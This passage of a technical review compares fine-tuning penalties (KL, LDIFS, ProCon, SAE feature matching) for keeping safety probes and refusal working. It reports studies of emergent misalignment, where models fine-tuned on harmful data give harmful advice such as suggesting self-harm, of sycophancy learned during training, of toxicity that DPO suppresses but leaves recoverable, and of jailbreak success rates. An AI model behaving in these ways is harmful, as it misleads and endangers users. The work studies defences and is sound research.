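They explain the gap by treating the model as a memory that links each place's hidden state, its "key", to an answer. Learning a new fact changes the scores for an old place in proportion to the dot product of the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A KL penalty acts on such changes in the answers, whereas the size of a weight change is the same whether or not the keys overlap. Because this calculation assumes that the keys stay fixed, it can explain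 why self-distillation protects the answers, but not why it also steadies the hidden states, which are the keys.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried restricting the penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position. This worked as well as using the whole vocabulary. Forgetting was about 3 points, compared with about 10 when they used 76 random tokens. So the likely tokens are enough to preserve these answers. Nielsen and colleagues' theorem suggests they may not be enough to preserve the hidden states, and measuring drift under the restricted penalty would help test this.

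### Suppressed behaviour can return

Training that stays close to a reference model can change behaviour without removing the internal mechanisms that produced the earlier behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues showed this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. DPO's loss compares each text's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model, although it has no separate KL term.

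One study found weight vectors in GPT-2 medium, a small older model, that promote toxic words when the units they belong to are active. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Small changes spread across many layers had shifted the hidden states so that the units were less active. A simple edit to the weights brought the toxicity back.

Lee and colleagues hypothesise that KL regularisation kept the changes small and spread out, but Luo and colleagues' results suggest that suppressing a behaviour may not require large weight changes anyway. Either way, it would still be correct after training to label one of these vectors as promoting toxic words, but its unit would respond less to the same prompts.

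Researchers have also used KL penalties against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in other areas too. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data about code, law, medicine and security, and computed the KL penalty on that same data. The penalty prevented the broad misalignment, even though the data didn't cover everyday questions.

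This result is weaker evidence of selective protection than it seems, because the penalty also stopped the models from learning the narrow harmful behaviour. It interfered with some harmless learning too, including an artificial arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's.

The protection may also depend on keeping the penalty in place. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but found that it returned after very little training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment occurs because becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and is a more stable solution. If they are right, a KL penalty can block the easier solution without making it harder to reach once the penalty is removed, so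 a developer would need to keep the penalty on in every later round of training on such data.

How quickly misalignment appears and disappears can also depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately and permanently, but much of this was due to response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

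## What does matching hidden states preserve?

Rotating a model's hidden states can leave every output unchanged, so a KL penalty may miss the change, but a penalty on the hidden states themselves would detect it. Because probes read hidden states, this second penalty may help keep a frozen probe working. It doesn't guarantee that, since the overall distance can be small even when a concept has been lost completely.

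### From teacher and student networks to LDIFS

Matching hidden states began as a form of distillation. Learning without Forgetting matched the outputs of the student and teacher networks, and less-forgetting learning, also from 2016, matched their last-layer hidden states instead. Earlier layers are harder to match when the two networks have different architectures, because their hidden states may differ in length and their entries need not correspond. Mukhoti and colleagues list several later workarounds, such as adding attention layers or matching the boundaries at which neurons activate. In continued training, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the developer can subtract one hidden state from the other.

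LDIFS does this at several layers. The name is short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space", where "feature" means a hidden state and has nothing to do with sparse autoencoders. The loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ*(x)‖²

where Φ(x) comes from the current model's hidden states on input x, and Φ*(x) from the reference model's. Most of the experiments use a version of CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with their captions. It represents an image as 50 tokens of 768 numbers each. At each of five points spread through the network, Mukhoti and colleagues join the 50 token vectors into one vector of 38,400 numbers and scale it to length 1. Joining the five results gives Φ(x), with 192,000 numbers.

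LDIFS scales the vectors it compares to length 1, so the squared distance between two vectors with cosine c is 2 − 2c. This makes LDIFS a cosine penalty in practice, and doubling every hidden state at a layer does not change the penalty.

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten image datasets, one at a time. They tried seven values of λ between 0.01 and 100 and chose 10. Their main measure of forgetting uses newly fitted classifiers, but their appendix also reports a measure much closer to a frozen probe, which relies on CLIP's ability to classify images without extra training. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the model picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector. In the runs below, fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, so the class vectors act as fixed linear classifiers that suited the original model.

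The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on eight datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of everyday objects and animals. The fixed-classifier averages come from the paper's results for individual datasets.

| Training | EuroSAT, fixed classifier | EuroSAT, refitted | CIFAR-100, fixed classifier | CIFAR-100, refitted |
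|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −10.8 | −3.8 | −4.6 | −0.1 |
| L2 anchoring | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| LDIFS | +2.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 barely affected the accuracy of the refitted classifiers but lowered that of the fixed ones by 4.6 points. The hidden states still contained the information, but the old classifiers could no longer use it as well. LDIFS prevented nearly all of this drop in accuracy. L2 anchoring did about as well, but the model reached only 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.0% for LDIFS and 88.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

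This is the most direct evidence so far that an anchor can keep a frozen linear readout working, but the averages hide larger changes. After LDIFS training on CIFAR-100, the fixed classifier for RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes, lost 6.9 points, while a refitted one lost only 0.4. The fixed classifier for house numbers gained 8.2 points, so its outputs changed too. These classifiers pick the largest of several scores and don't use a threshold. A probe with a fixed threshold might do worse, because the threshold could go out of date.

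LDIFS also reduced forgetting more than older forms of distillation. Mukhoti and colleagues trained CLIP on house numbers, then on CIFAR-10 (another set of small photographs), then on aerial scenes. Accuracy on the house numbers ended 3.8 points below its peak with Learning without Forgetting, 3.2 points below with last-layer matching, and 0.4 points below with LDIFS. They also fine-tuned nine image models, including four versions of CLIP, on the large ImageNet dataset. LDIFS led to the least forgetting in all nine, as measured by refitted classifiers.

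### Layers, tokens and anchor data

Matching only the last layer is much less effective. When Mukhoti and colleagues tried this on EuroSAT, the model forgot more, and its hidden states across all five points moved further from the original's. Earlier layers can change a lot while their combined result stays similar. A developer whose probe reads layer 12 should therefore include layer 12 in the penalty. The penalty can also include every layer, but that takes more memory, which is why LDIFS uses five.

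How the penalty combines tokens can matter just as much. LDIFS joins all of an input's token vectors before scaling them, so tokens with large hidden states dominate the cosine. This could be a serious problem in language models, with their few unusually large hidden states. Suppose a text has one token whose hidden state has length 1,000 and 99 tokens whose hidden states have length 10. If all 99 ordinary hidden states reversed direction, the cosine for the whole text would still be

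(1,000,000 − 9,900)/(1,000,000 + 9,900) ≈ 0.98

Scaling each token's vector separately would fix this, as would leaving the outliers out.

Mukhoti and colleagues used the model's new training images as anchor data, and this kept hidden states close on other datasets too. When they computed the penalty only on satellite images, hidden states for everyday photographs and traffic signs stayed closer to the original model's than under any other method they plotted. They conclude that a developer doesn't need to collect separate data. That may be too optimistic for language models, whose new training data can be nothing like the prompts a safety probe has to screen.

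### How a small concept can disappear

Suppose a hidden state moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 0), and a probe reads a concept from the second entry. The cosine between the old and new states is 10/√101, or about 0.995. The squared distance is 1, about 1% of the old state's squared length. Both measures show little change, but the probe's reading falls from 1 to 0.

Other movements from (10, 1, 0) have similar or larger distances but don't erase the concept:

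| New state | Cosine with the old state | Squared distance | Concept reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| (11, 1, 0) | above 0.999 | 1 | 1 |
| (20, 2, 0) | 1 | 101 | 2 |

Neither distance distinguishes the first two rows. The distances differ most in the last row, where the whole state doubles: the squared distance is large, but the cosine distance is zero even though the probe's score doubles and may cross its threshold. An unscaled squared distance is therefore safer for a developer with a fixed threshold. However, its size depends on the layer and the model, so a λ chosen for one model may be far too weak or too strong for another.

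With the scaling and λ that LDIFS uses, erasing the concept at one layer would add only 10 × (2 − 2 × 0.995), or about 0.1, to the loss. Training will still erase the concept if doing so reduces the task loss by more than that. A much larger λ would protect the concept, but it would also block harmless movements of the same size, such as the one in the second row. This problem is worse in a real model, where a hidden state can move in thousands of directions without affecting the probe.

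One alternative to matching raw hidden states is to compare sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which separate small concepts from large ones. Morelli and colleagues compare the two methods in CLIP, and Zhang and colleagues compare them on TRACE, a series of language tasks.

### Emergent misalignment with LDIFS and KL

Kaczér and colleagues tested LDIFS alongside the KL penalty in their work on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on each of their four harmful datasets, using 5,400 examples from each. They then asked each model 24 general questions and had another language model score the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They also used held-out questions from each model's training domain to test whether it had learned the narrow behaviour.

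The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, LDIFS | General, KL | Own domain, no penalty | Own domain, LDIFS | Own domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 26.8 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 |

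LDIFS made almost no difference to either kind of misalignment, while the KL penalty cut the general kind by about 90%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For legal data at the same KL strength, the paper reports 2.2% in this table and 3.0% in another.

The researchers also compared the penalties with methods that change the training prompt, the data or the hidden states:

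- Preventive steering adds a vector associated with "evil" behaviour to the hidden states during training. The weights then don't have to shift in that direction to fit the harmful data, and the researchers remove the vector afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting works in a similar way, but uses an instruction telling the model that it is an evil assistant.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary, harmless chat examples, here equal to 5% of the training data. The researchers either chose them at random or selected those that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, leaving out refusals.

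The experiments also included two harmless learning tasks. In one, the model had to do arithmetic with redefined operators. With + and × swapped, for example, "4 + 2" equals 8. In the other, it answered questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero on both.

| Method | Misaligned, general (legal data) | Misaligned, legal questions | Accuracy, + and × swapped | Accuracy, Faroese |
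|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.3 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| LDIFS | 26.8 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Preventive steering | 1.0 | 3.9 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 18.1 | 34.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.3 | 21.2 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Interleaving, selected | 0.8 | 21.7 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty completely blocked learning of the swapped operators and of two harder versions of the task. It didn't block learning of Faroese, probably because the original model was less confident about its Faroese answers than about the meaning of +. LDIFS didn't block learning of either task.

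Kaczér and colleagues favour interleaving with selected examples, since it prevented general misalignment without interfering with anything else they measured. Preventive steering did slightly better on general misalignment across the four datasets, but at the same strength it failed badly in a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics. A smaller model reached 90.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 87.7% with a KL penalty and only 38.3% with steering. They didn't try LDIFS in that test or on the 32-billion-parameter model, where the KL penalty cut general misalignment after training on legal data from 40.8% to 5.8%.

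### Was the LDIFS penalty strong enough?

The paper reports no distances between hidden states, so we don't know whether LDIFS held them in place, and the results at different penalty strengths suggest that it didn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear case of functional drift, which would require the hidden states to have stayed in place while the model became misaligned.

Kaczér and colleagues tried five values of λ for each penalty, from 0.01 to 1. On the legal data, they got:

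| λ | LDIFS, general | LDIFS, legal | KL, general | KL, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.8 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 26.0 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 26.9 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Strengthening the KL penalty a hundredfold reduced misalignment from nearly full to almost none, but the same increase for LDIFS had no effect. The researchers reported λ = 1 for LDIFS only because it was the largest value they had tried. Mukhoti and colleagues used 10, although values of λ don't transfer reliably between such different models.

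The model also learned to give harmful answers on the same data where LDIFS compared its hidden states with the original model's. The penalty covered every fifth layer, so the last matched layer must have been close to the output. If the hidden states there had barely changed, the few remaining layers would have had to produce all of the new behaviour. Fine-tuning could have changed those layers enough to do so, but a simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak to keep the hidden states similar.

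The flat results are more puzzling given the paper's formula, which uses raw squared distances and leaves out the scaling to length 1. Raw distances in a language model are often large, so λ = 1 should have had a visible effect. Perhaps the code averages over the thousands of entries in each hidden state, or scales the distance in some other way that makes the penalty tiny.

So a weak anchor best explains these results. This also applies to the arithmetic task, where the model may have learned new operators only because LDIFS hardly restrained it. A better test would increase λ until the hidden states moved much less than under ordinary fine-tuning, then measure misalignment and learning again.

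In the sweep, a light KL penalty could also be somewhat selective, reducing general misalignment more than the narrow behavior the model was trained on. On the code data, λ = 0.01 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 1.1% and left insecure coding at about 52%. On the medical data, λ = 0.03 roughly halved general misalignment without reducing bad medical advice. The penalty was much less selective on the legal data.

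### Matching hidden states on alignment data

The anchor data may also have been a problem. LDIFS compared hidden states on harmful training examples, the inputs where the model most needs to change to learn its task. A developer could instead compare them on examples of good behaviour. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of using a limited amount of such data to prevent unwanted generalisation. One penalises the squared distance between the two models' hidden states, averaged over every layer.

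In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as anchor data. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. Every method traded one goal against the other. A KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, ahead of matching hidden states. Simply adding the anchor examples to the training data made general alignment slightly worse.

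Matching hidden states looked better in the second experiment. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming answers that it could otherwise recognise as wrong. The anchor data were replies correcting users' mistakes about capital cities.

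Both the KL penalty and hidden-state matching were promising here. The best result came from gradient projection, which removes the part of each training update that lies along the gradient of the loss on the alignment data. These differences are uncertain because the error bars were wide, even with six training runs per method. The researchers also judged the methods only by behaviour, so the experiments don't show whether a frozen probe for sycophancy would have kept working.

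The anchor data had to be close in subject to the behaviour being protected. Only alignment examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors. In a simpler experiment, the researchers taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points on a plane, using a rule that depended on an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours for words naming positive emotions, and accuracy on every other kind of word fell to zero. Mixing in a few examples with random strings soon restored much of the accuracy on strings, but accuracy on words for negative emotions recovered slowly. Although this experiment used added training examples rather than a penalty, it suggests that concepts similar to the one being changed are the hardest to protect, and that anchor data should include plenty of examples of them.

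### Anchoring one direction

If the developer already knows which direction matters, the penalty can apply to that direction alone. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, do this for the direction that controls refusal in chat models. At each layer l, they average the hidden states at the last token of harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get the refusal direction rₗ.

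They measured drift by recomputing this direction during fine-tuning and taking its cosine with the original. The direction drifted in all three models they tested (LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B), even though the training data contained only reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. It changed most sharply in the first epoch. In the LLaMA models the drift tended to grow with depth, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers.

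Their method, ProCon, keeps the original direction fixed and penalises changes in each hidden state's projection onto it:

total loss = task loss + α × average of Σ |rₗ·hₗⱼ − rₗ·h*ₗⱼ|

The sum runs over all layers l and all response tokens j. Here h is the current hidden state and h* is the reference model's. If r is the second axis, moving a hidden state from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 0) adds 1 to the sum, while moving it instead to (25, 1, 7) adds nothing.

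This is the change in the score of a linear probe with coefficients r. The same formula would therefore work for any other linear probe if its coefficients replaced r, although Du and colleagues tested only refusal.

Du and colleagues write the penalty as an L2 norm, which for a single number is its absolute value, so it behaves differently from a squared penalty near the reference. In the earlier one-weight example, with task loss (w − 4)², a penalty of λ|w| would hold the weight at exactly 0 once λ reached 8. In principle, a strong enough ProCon penalty can stop a projection from moving at all on the anchor data.

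The refusal direction can still rotate. Suppose the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 0) before training and by (1, 1) afterwards, with r along the first axis. Every projection onto r could stay the same, so a frozen probe along r would give the same scores. But a newly computed refusal direction would be 45° away from the old one. The later layers could also start responding differently to a projection that hasn't changed.

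### What ProCon preserved

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 dialogues. They tested safety with harmful requests, some plain and others wrapped in "jailbreak" prompts designed to get past refusals. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of standard harmless phrases. They measured task accuracy on 500 reasoning problems.

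In the table, "weak" means α = 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training. "Warm-up" means α = 1 or 2 for an initial period, followed by fine-tuning with no penalty. "Safety data" means 1,000 added safety examples. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then task accuracy, both in percent.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
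| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Weak ProCon | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Warm-up ProCon | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Weak ProCon, safety data | 17.0 / 66.8 | 12.5 / 76.8 | 21.2 / 75.8 |
| Warm-up ProCon, safety data | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

Even the weak penalty made LLaMA2 and Qwen2 much safer with almost no effect on task accuracy, but it helped LLaMA3 much less. Keeping a strong penalty (α = 1 or 2) throughout training made the models safer still, but they learned the task less well. Penalising only one direction can therefore also impair learning, perhaps because the penalty applies at every layer and every response token. Restricting it to the last layer weakened the protection in all three models. In LLaMA2, attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time instead of 28.8%. This matches what Mukhoti and colleagues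 found with LDIFS.

The warm-up applies a strong penalty early in training, when the refusal direction would otherwise move fastest, and the model then learns the task without a penalty. About four epochs of warm-up were enough for the LLaMA models, but Qwen2 needed about 16, more than the ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning that followed. Adding the safety data halved the warm-up needed. Leaving a very light penalty on after the warm-up (α = 0.001 or 0.01) gave small and inconsistent improvements.

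The safety examples address the anchor-data problem. Reasoning problems and everyday dialogue are nearly all harmless, so without the safety examples the penalty mostly fixes the projections of harmless prompts onto the refusal direction. The projections of harmful requests can still move towards the harmless values. Du and colleagues make a related argument using Fisher information.

The penalty's effect is harder to separate from the effect of training on the safety examples. For LLaMA2, the examples alone reduced attack success to 35.3%, the warm-up alone to 20.5%, and the two together to 12.9%, so each seems to contribute. The paper doesn't report results for the safety examples alone on LLaMA3 or Qwen2. SWAT, a competing method that first trains only the parts of the model that affect safety least, reduced attack success to 11.0% on LLaMA3 and 20.9% on Qwen2 with the same examples. ProCon's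 lead over SWAT was therefore small on both models.

Some results were also worse than the averages suggest. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LLaMA3's responses to an automated jailbreak method called PAIR scored 3.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.50 with the warm-up. The score fell to 1.98 only with the safety data. The tests covered harmful requests and reasoning problems, so they don't show whether the models began to refuse more harmless requests.

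Du and colleagues found that ProCon reduces both drift in the refusal direction and the loss of safety, and they conclude that the drift is one cause of the loss. This is suggestive, but penalizing an unrelated direction might also have slowed damaging changes in the model. Repeating the experiment with random directions would help rule this out. The experiments also don't test a frozen probe. After training with ProCon, the recomputed refusal direction was closer to the original, which is encouraging for such a probe but is only weak evidence that its threshold would still work.

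Surprisingly, the protection lasts through ten epochs of training without a penalty. In contrast, when Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty against emergent misalignment, the misalignment came back soon after they removed the penalty. The difference may come from the training data. Harmful examples keep pushing the model towards misalignment, while reasoning problems don't specifically train it to stop refusing, so the early drift may be mostly a side effect of large updates.

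A further test on LLaMA2 fits this explanation. Du and colleagues added 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests to the training data. Attack success was then 67.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.8% with the warm-up, about twice the warm-up's rate without those examples. Combining the warm-up with the safety data lowered the rate to 15.2%.

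## Can fine-tuning be made to keep sparse-autoencoder features?

ProCon can protect refusal because researchers already know which direction controls it. A developer with a library of labelled features has thousands of directions to protect, and a penalty on whole hidden states can miss changes in small features. Several recent methods instead pass the old and new hidden states through the same frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) and penalise changes in feature strengths.

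Penalising changes in feature strengths instead of hidden states doesn't help by itself. If a dictionary has one feature for each axis of a three-dimensional hidden state, the total squared change in feature strengths equals the squared distance between the old and new hidden states, so penalising either has the same effect. Something similar holds for real dictionaries. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* that as long as the same features stay active, the squared change in their strengths is a weighted squared distance between the hidden states. The weights depend on the active features' encoder directions.

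The advantage of features is that a penalty can treat some of them differently from others. Two methods make nearly opposite choices. SAE-FT, by Morelli and colleagues, penalises features that switch on where they used to be off. SAE-FD, by Zhang and colleagues, has a term that penalises changes in the strength of features that were already on. In the three-dimensional example, if the hidden state starts at (10, 1, 0), the first two features are active, and the penalties (before multiplying by λ) are:

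| New state | What changes | SAE-FT, new features | SAE-FD, old features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | The second concept disappears | 0 | 0.5 |
| (10, 1, 1) | A third concept appears | 0.33 | 0 |
| (20, 2, 0) | Everything doubles | 0 | 50.5 |

Each method also has another term, which changes this picture somewhat.

Freezing the SAE means assuming that the old dictionary can still describe the model after more training, and that an entry that corresponds to a concept now will still correspond to it later. The penalty also doesn't measure changes in anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, or in concepts that have no entry.

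### Keeping the same features active in CLIP

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the image encoder's final 512-dimensional vector from the 16 strongest of 2,048 features. They trained the SAE on the original model's vectors for the ImageNet training images and then froze it.

The penalty on new features adds up the strengths of all features that are active in the current model but weren't active in the original model on the same image. Since the SAE always keeps 16 features, an old feature that drops out makes room for a new one, which is then penalized. So the method discourages removals as well as additions. But it doesn't directly limit changes in the strength of features that stay active. A feature's strength can fall from 5 to 0.5 without penalty if the feature stays among the top 16.

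SAE-FT's other term is a residual penalty:

‖Δr − DΔs‖²

Here Δr is the change in the image's vector, Δs is the change in its feature strengths, and D is the matrix of dictionary directions. If e = r − Ds is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then the expression inside the bars is the new e minus the old e. The residual penalty therefore keeps the SAE's error on each image close to what it was before fine-tuning, which directly protects the dictionary's ability to reconstruct the model's vectors. Morelli and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, but that can't be quite right, because 2,048 directions can easily span a 512-dimensional space, and then every possible change lies within the span.

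The table compares SAE-FT with three alternatives. Squared-distance matching penalises ‖Δr‖², as LDIFS does, but only at the final vector. WiSE-FT fine-tunes without a penalty and then averages the new weights with the old ones.

| Training | CKA with original | FVU of old SAE | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
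| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Squared-distance matching | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary has an FVU above 1, which means its reconstructions are worse than using the average vector for every image. A constant shift in all the vectors could cause this without disturbing the features much. But centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores such shifts, and it fell to 0.40, so the arrangement of the images did change. The chat models tested by Galichin and colleagues were far milder cases.

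### How CKA can stay near 1 while features change

CKA compares how two models represent the same images. For each model, it subtracts the average vector from every image's vector and takes the dot product of every pair. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how close the two models' tables of dot products are to being proportional. Squared-distance matching scored 1.00 on CKA but kept only 67% of the features by Morelli and colleagues' measure.

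This can happen partly because the largest sources of variation dominate CKA. Suppose the vectors vary along two independent directions, with ten times as much variance along the first as along the second. If fine-tuning erases the second direction, CKA is still 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. A concept that accounts for 1% of the variance could disappear without changing CKA to three decimal places.

On the other hand, the overlap score may exaggerate the change, as Chopra's code comparison could. If a tiny movement swaps an image's 16th and 17th strongest features, the score drops as much as it would if the strongest feature were lost. The definition of overlap is also ambiguous. Morelli and colleagues treat it as the share of the original features that survive, which would mean squared-distance matching replaced a third of them. But in their appendix they divide by the "number of overall active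 features". If that means features active in either model, a score of 0.67 means that about 13 of 16 survived, and SAE-FT's 0.78 means that about 14 did.

CKA also doesn't change when the whole space is rotated, even though a rotation could break every old probe. The FVU here suggests the space didn't rotate substantially, because the old dictionary wouldn't fit if it had. FVU and overlap are more informative than CKA for someone who wants to keep using an old dictionary.

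### Re-weighting old features

SAE-FT changes how strongly the model uses its old features. The entropy of the feature strengths, which is highest when all active features are equally strong, fell from 2.63 to 2.36 with SAE-FT, but only to 2.60 with squared-distance matching. If the entropy is in natural logarithms, the drop with SAE-FT is equivalent to going from about 14 equally strong features to about 11.

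In one example, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Its strongest feature on that image was for schooners, and its second strongest was for pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the two features swapped places and the model classified the image correctly, but the schooner feature was still active. This is a sensible way to learn the task, since pirate ships look like schooners. But a monitor that raises an alarm when a feature passes a fixed strength could still fail after such a change.

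On ImageNet, there is little sign that freedom to re-weight lets the model learn more than squared-distance matching does. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, average accuracy on four shifted versions of it (such as sketches and other artistic renderings), and F1 scores on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs.

| Training | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet | iWildCam | Shifted iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
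| None (original model) | 68.3 | 59.5 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Squared-distance matching | 82.8 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |

On shifted ImageNet, SAE-FT leads squared-distance matching by 0.1 points, the same as the standard deviation across its three runs. The lead on shifted iWildCam is 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Morelli and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the original model's weakness on wildlife photographs, which left it more to learn. That's plausible, but the two methods tied exactly on the satellite images of FMoW, another dataset where the original model was weak.

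The results on ImageNet also depend heavily on the SAE's size. Morelli and colleagues tried four other combinations of dictionary size and number of active features, without retuning the penalties. Average accuracy on the shifted images fell to between 60.7 and 62.4, well below the 64.5 that squared-distance matching achieves without a dictionary. Retuning might recover much of the lost accuracy, but a developer who already has a labelled SAE can't choose its size to suit the penalty.

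SAE-FT at least adds little computing time. Each training step took 0.4% longer than with squared-distance matching, and training the SAE added about 5% to the total computing time.

### SAE-FD: storing features from earlier tasks

SAE-FD trains a language model on a series of tasks. After each task, Zhang and colleagues choose 200 of its training examples as anchor data and store the output of the last layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) at every token. While the model learns later tasks, each training step also runs a random batch of these examples through the current model. The frozen SAE converts the stored and current outputs into features, and the loss compares them in two ways:

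- The cosine loss is one minus the cosine between the old and new lists of feature strengths.
- The magnitude loss is the average squared change in strength among the features that were active when the example was stored.

The magnitude loss leaves inactive features free for new tasks, but the cosine loss does not, so Zhang and colleagues are only partly right to say that these features stay entirely free. The cosine loss covers all 32,768 features and uses their values before the SAE sets negative ones to zero. If 100 features were active at a strength of 1 and the rest were at −0.1, the inactive ones would make up about three quarters of the squared length of the vector of feature values, and would largely determine the cosine. Their actual effect depends on how close to zero their values are.

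SAE-FD's reference model also changes from task to task. The method compares each stored example with the model as it was at the end of that example's task, and it applies no penalty during the first task. If a feature labelled on the original model drifts during the first task, SAE-FD will then hold it in its new position. That makes sense for remembering tasks, but a developer who wants to keep the original labels would need to store outputs from the original model instead.

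The method adjusts λ to keep the penalty near a fixed share ρ of the total loss. The target is

λ = ρ/(1 − ρ) × task loss/feature loss

with ρ = 0.15. If the task loss is 1.7 and the feature loss is 0.1, the target is 3, which makes the penalty 0.3 out of a total of 2. To avoid sudden jumps, λ moves only 5% of the way towards the target at each step, and it always stays between 0.2 and 10.

The adaptive rule behaves differently from the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, which pulls harder the further the weights move. Suppose the feature loss is d², where d is the distance the features have moved. With a fixed λ, the pull back would be proportional to d, but the adaptive rule makes λ proportional to 1/d², so the pull is proportional to 1/d and weakens as the features move away. In practice, λ usually started a task high, often at its maximum of 10, and on one short task it then fell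 to its minimum of 0.2.

### Results on TRACE

TRACE trains a model on eight tasks in a fixed order, including judging the stance of central-bank statements, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Zhang and colleagues report the average final score across the tasks and the backward transfer, which is the average change in each earlier task's score since the model learned it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SAE-FD reached an average score of 52.70% with a backward transfer of −0.46%. Some individual tasks changed more than this. The score on science questions fell by 3.6 points, while the score on one set of arithmetic problems rose by 2.4.

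GORP, the strongest published method in their comparison for this model, scored 50.40% and −0.70%. But it trained for only one epoch per task, while SAE-FD trained for three to seven, so the difference is weak evidence about the penalties. On a separate set of four classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues' own model with no protection scored 85.6%, higher than every published method they list, which shows that training settings can matter more than the choice of method.

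Comparisons between their own runs are more useful:

| Model | Training | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAE-FD | 52.70 | −0.46 |
| Llama-2 | Cosine loss only | 51.29 | −0.51 |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude loss only | 52.57 | −0.84 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed λ of 1 | 51.41 | −2.38 |
| Vicuna | No protection | 40.2 | −15.4 |
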